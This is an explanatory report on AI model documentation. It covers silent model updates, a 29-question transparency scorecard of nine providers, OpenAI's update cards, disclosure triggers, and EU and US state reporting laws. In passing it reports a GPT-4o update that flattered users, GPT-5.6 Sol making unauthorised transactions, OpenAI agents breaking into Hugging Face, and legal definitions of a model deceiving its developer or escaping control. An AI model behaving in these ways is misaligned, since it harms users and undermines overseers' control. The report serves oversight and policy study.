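The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the API name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Over 19 months, it made ten documented releases under that name, about one every two months. For one of them, DeepSeek-V2.5, it combined a general model with a coding model. It kept both old names, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-coder", so that customers' software would continue to work, which it did, but with a different model.

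Suppose one researcher tested "deepseek-chat" in June 2024 and another repeated the test in late 2025 and got a different result. The second researcher may have made a mistake, or the model may have changed. The date of each test would help settle which, since DeepSeek's release notes record when the company switched models. But most of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor checked omitted the test date.

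Because DeepSeek published those notes, the ten releases weren't silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's own definition. They better support the narrower claim that a model can change while its name stays the same. Other companies document this too. Anthropic tells developers that its aliases "update over time", and Google's automatically updated alias always points to the latest stable version.

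Moving names also have an advantage, because a customer who calls an alias gets every fix without changing its own software. A customer who pins a snapshot (keeps calling the same fixed version) also keeps its faults. A pharmacy, for example, should probably want the newest safety training. The objection is only to changing a model without telling anyone.

### The scorecard for nine providers

Abraham and Bucknall turned their definitions into a scorecard of 29 questions and applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The questions cover version names, release notes, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, links between safety tests and served versions, repeatability, and whether outsiders can monitor the model.

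| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives models identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9, in part |
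| Lets an outsider match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Some questions carry up to three points, so the maximum total is 37. The average was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Cohere scored 22, which is a slightly larger share of its possible points than OpenAI's 23, because two chatbot questions didn't apply to it.

The total scores are less informative than the individual answers. Up to 12 of the 37 points depend on how a company retires old models, such as how many days' notice it gives, compared with seven for linking safety tests to versions. A company could raise its total substantially by giving customers longer notice, without making its cards more informative.

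Release notes describe launches and prices much more reliably than changes in behaviour. Only three or four of the nine companies (the paper gives both numbers) document how an existing version's behaviour has changed. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host models on four questions of their own. Six got three points and Fireworks AI got two. Together AI was the only one to publish the numerical precision of the models it runs, which suggests the others could too.

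### From the evaluation to the served model

A customer who relies on a card's test results has to know that the results apply to the model answering the customer's questions. Abraham and Bucknall call this link a *chain of custody*, a term from criminal evidence. To complete the chain, an outsider would need to connect the identifier the API returns to the snapshot in the safety report and to the usage policy that applied to that snapshot.

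OpenAI labels the tested models "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" in its GPT-5 card. Its API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores. If an auditor tests the API and gets worse results, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the card was wrong or the auditor tested a different version.

Anthropic comes closest to closing this gap. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its full model identifiers has referred permanently to one snapshot, even though the identifiers no longer contain a date. Anthropic states in the Claude Opus 4.7 card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards, so not all of them describe the released model. Reporting the highest score is sensible for a test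 meant to rule out danger, provided the card identifies which snapshot each score came from.

Anthropic still got no point on the scorecard for letting an outsider match the served model to its evaluation from public information. This seems harsh, because a fixed identifier plus a statement about the final snapshot arguably qualifies. But Abraham and Bucknall wanted proof that the API used the same weights, system prompt and filters as the evaluation. Hardly any online service proves to its customers what runs on its servers, so a zero on that standard isn't very surprising.

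They cite the hosting company Replicate as evidence that stronger links are possible. Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents, so any change produces a different code. A tester can record the hash and later call the same version. The tester still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but an accidental or undisclosed change is much easier to notice.

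Naming the tested snapshot is much easier than proving what a server runs. It takes one line, reveals no trade secret and would help every customer who pins a version. Eight of the nine companies didn't do it. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, so most of them had done the harder work of testing but didn't identify the snapshot they tested. The omission looks more like the result of a missing template field than a refusal to disclose.

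The scorecard has weaknesses. One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but didn't score the companies independently. The scores reflect only what an outsider could learn from public documents and ordinary API access. Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study, which probably lowered its score. Any company may also keep excellent internal records that outsiders can't see. Many of the cited documents date from May 2026 or earlier, so the scorecard doesn't reflect OpenAI's more recent update cards.

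Companies' terms of service could also hinder outside checks. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking outright, and five other companies restrict competing uses in language broad enough to cover it. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025. Abraham and Bucknall want a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. The clauses don't seem to deter many academics, who publish thousands of such tests, but a small firm that depends on one supplier might reasonably hesitate to publish bad results.

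### Measurements of drift

Researchers were looking for unannounced changes well before chatbots became popular. Abraham and Bucknall trace the work to a 2021 paper by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, "Did the Model Change?", on commercial machine learning services. "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?", published in 2024 by Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was one of several studies that found changes in language models already in use. The models in these studies are long obsolete. Work from 2025 and 2026 concentrates on cheap ways for an outsider to detect that a model behind an API has changed. These methods can detect a change, but they can't identify its cause or show whether the new version is safer.

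The clearest measurement of such changes comes from OpenAI, which in October 2025 published scores for the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The August version came out eight days after the GPT-5 card.

| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Acceptable answers, emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
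| Acceptable answers, extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy on short factual questions | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Rate of false answers on those questions | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The share of unacceptable answers about mental health fell from about 73% to 7% between two versions of the same product seven weeks apart. The test exaggerates the difference because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary conversations. Even so, a study of how ChatGPT responds to people in distress could have reached one conclusion in September and the opposite one in October.

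Accuracy on factual questions fell slightly as the mental health scores rose. Readers know this only because OpenAI repeated tests unrelated to the purpose of the update.

### OpenAI's update cards

These documents are the best evidence that cards can be updated after release. OpenAI had no card for the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. It published the October 2025 scores 24 days after the new version went live, and it published the August and October 2026 update cards on the day the new versions began to reach users.

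| Update card | Names for the tested versions | What it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3 | The original card remains the main document |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | gpt-5.2-instant and gpt-5.2-thinking | An approach to safety "largely the same" as in two earlier cards |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | "August" and "July" versions | The set of safeguards in the July card |
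| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October 2026 | October version | The safeguards used for GPT-5.6 |

The 2026 update cards contain a lot of new testing. For the August update to *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI repeated its tests on prohibited content, images, mental health, jailbreaks, prompt injection, medical questions, factual errors and dangerous capabilities. But the August card omits the July card's chapters on alignment and bias. The October card for OpenAI's GPT-6 models has an alignment chapter, which includes tests of whether a model obeys restrictions and warnings.

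Repeating the tests revealed a drop that the earlier model's results would not have shown. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 24-page October card, highlights the score for emotional reliance among users under 18. It fell from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.734 for GPT-6 Luna, the model that free users were about to get.

Carrying safeguards over by reference is risky because they may perform differently on the new model. One of the July safeguards is a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer. OpenAI explained in July that it trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model, because the patterns differ between models. "The same set of safeguards" can therefore mean only that the design is the same. In July, the monitoring system as a whole caught 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity cases in a deliberately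 hard test, but this figure may not hold for the August models.

References to earlier cards also scatter the information. To understand the safety measures for GPT-5.2, a reader has to combine OpenAI's December card with the August GPT-5 card and the November GPT-5.1 addendum, and work out which parts still apply.

Naming versions by month helps readers tell them apart, but a tester can't use the month to call a specific snapshot. "August" distinguishes the new GPT-5.6 Sol from the July one, and both were in use at once. ChatGPT's ordinary chats ran the August version, while Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and ChatGPT Work still ran July's. A month also stops being a unique label if a model changes twice within it, as GPT-6 Luna soon did. The first GPT-6 Luna came out on September 22 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). OpenAI then published an update card on October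 7 and another addendum for an "October 29, 2026 Update", making three documented releases under one name in 37 days.

Scores on the test of medical questions for clinicians show how easily readers could confuse the versions:

| Model | July 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 44.1 |

Much of the drop in medical scores may come from less reasoning rather than from the update making both models worse at medicine. The August models were for everyday chat, and OpenAI ran the August card's safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting. That card compares its medical scores with those of GPT-5.5 Instant, not with those of the July versions, so readers who want to compare the July and August models of the same name have to open both cards and guess why the scores differ.

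The scores reported for older models can also change. In both cards, OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch. This is a fair way to compare a new model with what people are using now, but it also means that the scores for "GPT-5.5" in two cards may come from different versions of the model.

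None of these cards follows up properly on an earlier card's predictions. In July, OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its content rules in real use. It couldn't fairly compare the equivalent forecast for GPT-5.5 with what happened because it had changed its forecasting method so much. OpenAI promised to make such checks possible in future cards. A standing field for earlier predictions and their outcomes would help hold it to that promise.

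### Revisions at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI has a place for corrections within the card itself. The July card for GPT-5.6 and the November card for GPT-6.2 both begin with a heading for a change log.

There is less evidence that Anthropic and Google routinely log changes to their models. Both have revised cards after publication, Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these revisions improved the documents and didn't record a change in a model. Only two companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes, and the paper doesn't name the companies.

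Anthropic and Google rely more on new documents for new versions. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports how refusal rates and other safety scores changed from Gemini 3 Pro, though it uses family names for both. In its risk reports, Anthropic can also reassess models already in public use. Neither approach covers a new system prompt or filter introduced between two numbered versions.

### When should a change require disclosure?

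Rules and company policies often require a new evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change, without saying how large a change that is. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- **Capability:** a model's scores on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a threshold, its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears. The company must evaluate the model again in full.
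- **Drift:** its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold. The company must update its documentation.
- **Component:** the company modifies a part such as the system prompt, a filter, a tool or the routing. It must log the change publicly within a set time.

They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, so the best way to judge the idea is to try it on ordinary changes.

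OpenAI puts its policy on when a model must ask for approval into the system message, partly so that it can update the policy quickly. If OpenAI made a small change to that message by shortening the policy to reduce interruptions, the component trigger would require a log entry. The other two triggers would probably not require one unless their fixed prompts included purchases and similar actions, because the model's knowledge and its refusals of harmful questions would stay the same. Yet in OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was about five times as likely to make unauthorised transactions without such a policy.

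Suppose the company adds a filter that blocks more questions about dangerous viruses. It would have to log the filter, and the jump in refusals could also set off the capability trigger, which applies whether refusals rise or fall. The company would have to run a full evaluation for a change that probably made the product safer. If it had to finish that evaluation before deploying the filter, it might leave a known jailbreak unfixed for weeks.

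So the proposal could require only one line for a dangerous change but a full evaluation for a protective one. Both problems look fixable. The safety prompts could include tasks in which the model spends money or edits files, and a company could install an urgent filter immediately and test it afterwards. The company should still run that test, because a filter that blocks an attacker may also block a hospital virologist.

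The component trigger is harder to fix because someone has to decide which changes are too trivial to report. A system prompt that includes today's date, for example, changes every midnight, and a public log of those changes would be useless. If the company decides, the trigger again depends on a standard as vague as "material". An automatic test on fixed prompts could decide instead, but companies may learn to keep their scores on those prompts steady while behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this risk and suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret.

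Even so, the component log seems the most useful part of the proposal and the easiest to adopt. A company that manages its software competently already knows when it changed a filter. It could publish the date, the affected snapshots and a sentence on the purpose without revealing how the filter works. Users who notice a model behaving differently could then check whether anything had changed that week.

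A new jailbreak would not set off any of the three triggers, because they all depend on a change that the company made. To cover new jailbreaks, the company would have to repeat its attack tests on a schedule, perhaps every few months while the model is on sale, and add the dated results to the original card, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

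## What the law now requires the documents to contain

Until recently, AI companies decided for themselves whether to publish a card and what to put in it. The European Union and California now prescribe some of the content, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. A list of legally required contents is also a template, so we can apply the earlier test by asking what would still be missing after a candid author had filled in every field.

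Documents that follow the EU's rules would leave fairly little unrecorded, but most of the information goes to regulators. The American state laws require much less information and make a larger share of it public.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU's AI Act is binding but describes companies' duties in broad terms. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, turns those duties into detailed commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties apply to new models from August 2, 2025, and the European Commission starts enforcing them a year later.

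The Code contains two reporting templates. The Model Documentation Form, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), covers most general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones. It has eight groups of fields:

- general information, including the model's name and versions, its release dates, and any earlier model that the company modified to make it
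- model properties, such as architecture, size, and types of input and output
- distribution channels and licences
- use, including intended or prohibited uses and the kinds of product the model suits
- the training process, with reasons for the main choices
- data, including its sources, amount and selection, and any checks for illegal material and bias
- the computation used in training
- energy use

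The form suggests lengths for many answers, such as 20 words on architecture and 200 on intended uses. Each field also has boxes showing who may receive the answer: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build on the model. The AI Office and national authorities have to request the information. There is no box for the public, although the Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information.

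On this form, a company can give some readers less precise answers than others. The AI Office can get the number of parameters to two significant figures, while the pharmacy gets a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. A company that refuses to publish its model's size, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could complete the form and still keep the number from the public.

The form also covers the AI models that generated synthetic training data. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose these models. Only the authorities can see the answer, so the pharmacy can't learn from it which models' patterns of refusal it might inherit.

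The form covers the size and origin of the test data but has no field for test results, so a candid author could complete it without giving any scores. The pharmacy can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer, subject to trade secret protections. The pharmacy could ask, for example, which system prompt the safety tests used, but this right helps only customers who already know what to ask.

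### The EU's safety and security model report

The Code's other template applies only to models "with systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must give the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the requirements, which fall into five parts:

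1. **Description.** The company describes the model's abilities and tendencies, how people use it and are likely to use it, the versions on sale and the differences between them, and how it should behave, including the system prompt.
2. **Reasons for proceeding.** The company justifies in detail why the risk is acceptable and with what safety margin, states what foreseeable conditions would overturn that justification, and explains how it made the decision.
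3. **Risks, tests and safeguards.** The company gives all relevant test results, how it elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes the limits of its safeguards and its plans for the model over the next six months.
4. **Outside reports.** The company includes available reports from independent evaluators and explains why it chose them, or why it had none.
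5. **Changes to the wider risk landscape.** The company reports developments that affect how anyone should manage these risks, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send the second and fifth parts without delay. The system cards that Stein-Perlman criticised did almost the reverse, giving the results but leaving out the reasons.

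The elicitation requirements are also stricter than STREAM's in that the company must describe the resources its testers had, which under the Code include time, staff and computing budgets. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, far longer than outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The company must explain how it made its decision, but it still doesn't have to say who disagreed. It must also describe expected use, but no field directly requires the number of users. The Code lists that number only as one of the factors to consider when looking for risks.

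### California's transparency report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the developer to publish seven basic items by the time it releases such a model: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

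A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of four more:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps it took under its safety framework

The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries. An honest company could probably cover most of them in a paragraph saying it tested for the risks in its framework, the model stayed below every threshold, and one outside group helped. It wouldn't have to say which version it tested, how many attempts the model had, or why the thresholds were sensible.

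The definition of catastrophic risk further narrows what the report must cover. It includes only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model helped with a weapon, committed certain crimes without human oversight, or escaped control. Flattery, emotional reliance and political persuasion cause harm gradually across many conversations, so they fall outside the definition. The law therefore omits much the same harms as the companies' own lists of tracked categories.

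Large developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, outside assessment, security and internal use. If a company breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A company that promises to give its model ten attempts at every test task breaks the law if it allows only one. It would run much less risk of a penalty if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

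Two kinds of report go to the state and are exempt from public records requests. Large developers send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries can cover models that the company never releases, which usually have no card. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised information about these incidents once a year, but the law doesn't provide for a similar publication about internal use.

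California's incident form has only four fields: the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The EU's list has nine items, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The two also define reportable incidents differently. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model. In California, an incident without physical injury or catastrophic damage qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any reported injuries, so whether California's definition covers the break-in probably depends on whether they deceived OpenAI.

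### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), copies California's seven items and four summaries almost word for word. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and the deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement with the state every two years, but it covers their owners and contact people rather than their models.

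The most important difference is that a state office can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, without a new law. For example, it could require companies to publish how they elicited a model's abilities.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), describes similar frameworks and transparency reports. Companies must send summaries of risk from internal use to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that, unlike the other two states' laws, the Illinois law requires an independent third party to audit the company's compliance every year. The framework and audit requirements start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois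 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A company could pass a compliance audit by following a poor framework perfectly. Still, the Illinois law has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, so readers may learn from an audit that a company skipped tests it had promised, which the company would be unlikely to put in its own card.

This is how the laws cover the five kinds of information discussed so far:

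| Information | EU model report | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Methods, testers' resources and sample outputs; not public | Not required | Not in the bill's summary |
| Reasoning | Detailed justification, what would overturn it, and how the company decided; not public | General approach in the public framework, but no reasons for a particular release | Public framework, with an annual audit of compliance |
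| Deployment context | Current and expected use, versions and system prompt; not public | Intended uses and restrictions; public | Not in the bill's summary |
| Internal use | How the company uses the model, including to develop other models; not public | General approach is public; risk summaries go only to the state | General approach is public; risk summaries go to the state |
| Change after release | Updated report with a change log; not public | New public report for a "substantially modified" model | New report for a "substantially modified" model |

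"Not public" means the company doesn't have to publish the information. It can satisfy the Code by sending the AI Office a link to a public report.

### Who decides that a model has changed

SB 53 uses two similar phrases for different things. A "material modification" is a change to a company's safety framework, and the company must publish the modified framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". A company that releases a "substantially modified" model must publish a new transparency report.

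California and New York largely let the developer decide when a model has been substantially modified and so needs a new report. The developer's framework has to describe how it makes that decision, but the laws set no standard for the description. A company could count only a large gain on dangerous-capability tests as a substantial modification. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic wouldn't have met that definition, and a rewritten system prompt or a weaker filter might never require a new report either.

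The EU's Code requires an updated report when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. The Code doesn't define "materially", but its examples include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a change in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses, and better test methods. OpenAI's slider for reasoning effort and its always-on agents resemble items on this list. The company still judges first whether such changes are material, but the AI Office can compare that judgment with the examples.

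The EU's rule can also cover events that the company didn't cause. If a company writes that its safety case depends on nobody finding a universal jailbreak, and someone finds one, the company must update the report. If the company itself makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

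Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers are meant to replace such vague terms. They note that the Commission offers a numerical guideline for when a modification is substantial. But the guideline is based on computation and mainly fits further training. Removing an approval policy from a system prompt takes almost no computation, yet it can greatly increase unauthorised transactions.

California also defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, including later fine-tuning. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is outside the law, however capable it is. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

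### System cards as legal filings

California's SB 53 lets a developer comply by including the required information in its system card instead of a separate document, and New York copied this rule. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 cards already cover dangerous-capability tests, outside evaluators and safeguards in far more detail than the four summaries require. To comply, these companies may need to add little more than a release date and a list of languages to cards they would have written anyway.

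One framework may also be able to serve both jurisdictions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on other sources, including SB 53.

The law has probably already influenced at least one card. Anthropic's card of September 2026 includes a test of harmful manipulation, one of four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. OpenAI also signed the Code, so it has committed to assessing harmful manipulation even though it removed that risk from its own framework in 2025. The AI Office should receive that assessment even if OpenAI's cards leave it out.

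Outsiders can't normally compare a company's card with its EU model report. Companies have to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. They don't have to publish a summary if the model is about as safe as an earlier model that meets certain conditions.

Some of the information the EU requires is already public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares documents from eight developers with the Code's elicitation rule. It found that the documents reported flexible token limits for some hacking tests and scores for five attempts on some biological tests. Companies that voluntarily publish such details will find it hard to argue that all of them are too sensitive to release.

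### Fuller records or a lower bar?

The best evidence that legal forms will fill the gaps is that the law now requires some developers to publish a document at all. For a model above the computation threshold, California requires a report by the day of release, so a developer can't lawfully skip the document, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, or publish it weeks late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calling a release "experimental" may not avoid the requirement, although the law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and a company might argue that a public preview qualifies.

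Confidential forms can also make companies keep better records. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) justifies tracking information before a serious incident because that information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of the incident. The hours that testers spent on a model and the reasons for releasing it may be lost in the same way. If the company records them, even confidentially, an investigator may one day be able to read them.

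The legal minimum could instead become the norm. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach". Yet the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws have effectively set a national standard, because frontier developers operate across the country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the EU's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may influence expectations worldwide.

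The penalties may also encourage shorter cards. A company can be fined for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but not for leaving out a detail that the law doesn't require. The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer a short summary to 200 pages of claims. The company can also tell critics that regulators have the details. The maximum fine does little to offset these incentives, since $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer.

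So far, the largest companies haven't cut their documents to the legal minimum. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was still publishing long cards and timely updates to them. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote long cards before any law required them, so their cards are weak evidence of the law's effect. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a late draft of the Code with leading companies' existing commitments and found relevant passages in the companies' public documents. The Code will probably change more at companies that had written little.

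The optimists seem likely to be right about what companies record, and the pessimists about what the public gets to read. Their predictions differ most on elicitation and the reasons for a release. The AI Office should receive information on both, but neither California nor New York requires a company to publish either for a particular model. The quickest way to change that under any of these laws is for New York to use its power to add requirements by regulation.

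## Proposals for richer documentation

STREAM adds detail on dangerous-capability tests, Audit Cards on the people who run tests, and the Hazard-Aware System Card on the parts around a model. Six other proposals would change the whole form. Several replace prose headings with a *schema*, a template precise enough for a computer to read, compare and check for missing fields.

### Six designs

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report tests and designed the EvalCard, a short summary to be completed for each model. It lists the languages tested and, for each ability, the benchmark, metric, score and prompt style. It has separate rows for safety tests and risk assessments by outsiders. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to come with a way to report flaws and a published timetable for the developer's response.

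*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a factsheet that describes a test rather than a model. Its 27 questions fall into five groups: who made the test and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable it is. A completed factsheet would show, for example, whether a person, a program or another AI model grades the responses. These details matter because two benchmarks described as measuring "reasoning" may test quite different things.

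Every Eval Ever is a schema for recording single test runs, with a shared database of results. Evaluation Cards, a separate project from EvalCards, is a website that joins the records in Every Eval Ever to information about the benchmarks and models.

Reward Reports, which Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2022, were an early design for a document that is updated as its system changes. The developer writes down what the system should optimise, how users' reactions might change its behaviour and which events should prompt a revision, then logs each change. Such a report might have helped with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which is the kind of change a Reward Report is meant to record.

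*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov et al.) proposes a common core of only 20 to 30 fields that developers would add to their existing cards. The fields would include intended use, the exact names of the main benchmarks, the broad types of training data and the known areas of risk. The paper rejects three alternatives, arguing that a complete new framework would add to the many that already exist, voluntary advice wouldn't make documents comparable, and a worldwide legal standard would take too long.

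| Proposal | What it documents | Who fills it in | Can a computer read it? | Is it updated? | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | One model's test results | The developer | Partly; the layout is fixed | Yes, but with no set schedule | People choosing or overseeing a model |
| Eval Factsheets | One test | Whoever made the test | Partly, through an online form | No set schedule | People choosing a test or reading its results |
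| Every Eval Ever | One test run | Anyone with results, often by converting a log | Yes | New runs and corrections get new records | Mainly researchers |
| Evaluation Cards | Results, benchmarks and models together | Mostly a program, from existing sources | Yes | Daily | Researchers, policymakers and developers |
| Reward Reports | What a system optimises, and its effects | The developer | No, mostly prose | Yes, with a log of changes | Developers, regulators and affected people |
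| Common core | One model, in 20 to 30 fields | The developer | Yes | Planned tracking across versions | Regulators, auditors and buyers |

### One record for each test run

Meta's LLaMA 65B model has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The difference came from the *harness*, the program that gives the model the questions and grades its answers. A reader who saw only one score could not tell how much it depended on the harness.

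When different test setups produce two different scores, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both as valid records and includes the setup in each. A record covers who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, including whether higher is better, since 0.31 may be a good score for toxicity but a poor one for coding. An optional companion file contains every question and answer.

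By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, covering about 22,000 models and 2,300 benchmarks. Contributors can leave most fields empty. For three widely used harnesses, a converter turns the harness's own log into a record, so nobody has to retype the settings.

A field could enter the schema only if someone had already reported the information, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and other people were likely to have it. These rules are sensible for starting a database, but they exclude any information that nobody has published before, so the schema can only spread existing good practice.

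### How Evaluation Cards joins the records

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) based the design in *Evaluation Cards* on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run or use AI evaluations. Their program combines Every Eval Ever, two public catalogues with details such as a model's size and release date, and benchmark descriptions that a language model drafts from papers and online repositories.

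The program has to match names that refer to the same thing, because one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. The team checked 200 matches of each kind and found that 98.3% were correct for models, 86.7% for metrics and 77.4% for benchmarks. A wrong match can merge two benchmarks or split one in two, so an apparent disagreement between testers may be a matching error. The program groups results for dated snapshots under the family name but keeps the date.

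Each score then gets a path with up to five levels. Here is the path for a reported score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH":

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that reports several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
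| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The same number looks less impressive once the reader knows it covers one part of one version of the test. Warnings also apply to the full path, so a problem with one split doesn't count against every result in the family.

### The four signals

The site calculates four signals from these records. In the June 2026 version they worked as follows.

**Reproducibility** is about whether somebody else could rerun the test. The program flags a result if the record omits the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, or the maximum length of an answer. For tests of AI agents, the record must also include the harness, the plan and the limits of the test. A record with four of these five fields gets the same flag as a record with none, although the site lists the missing fields.

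Completeness measures how well a benchmark is documented. It is the average score of 28 fields, each rated from 0 to 1. A field with two of its four parts filled scores 0.5.

**Provenance** is who reported the score (the developer, an outsider or both together) and whether anyone else has reported it. The site also lists risks associated with the benchmark.

**Comparability** is a check on whether different reports agree. The program flags a set of scores when

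(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the scale) > 0.05.

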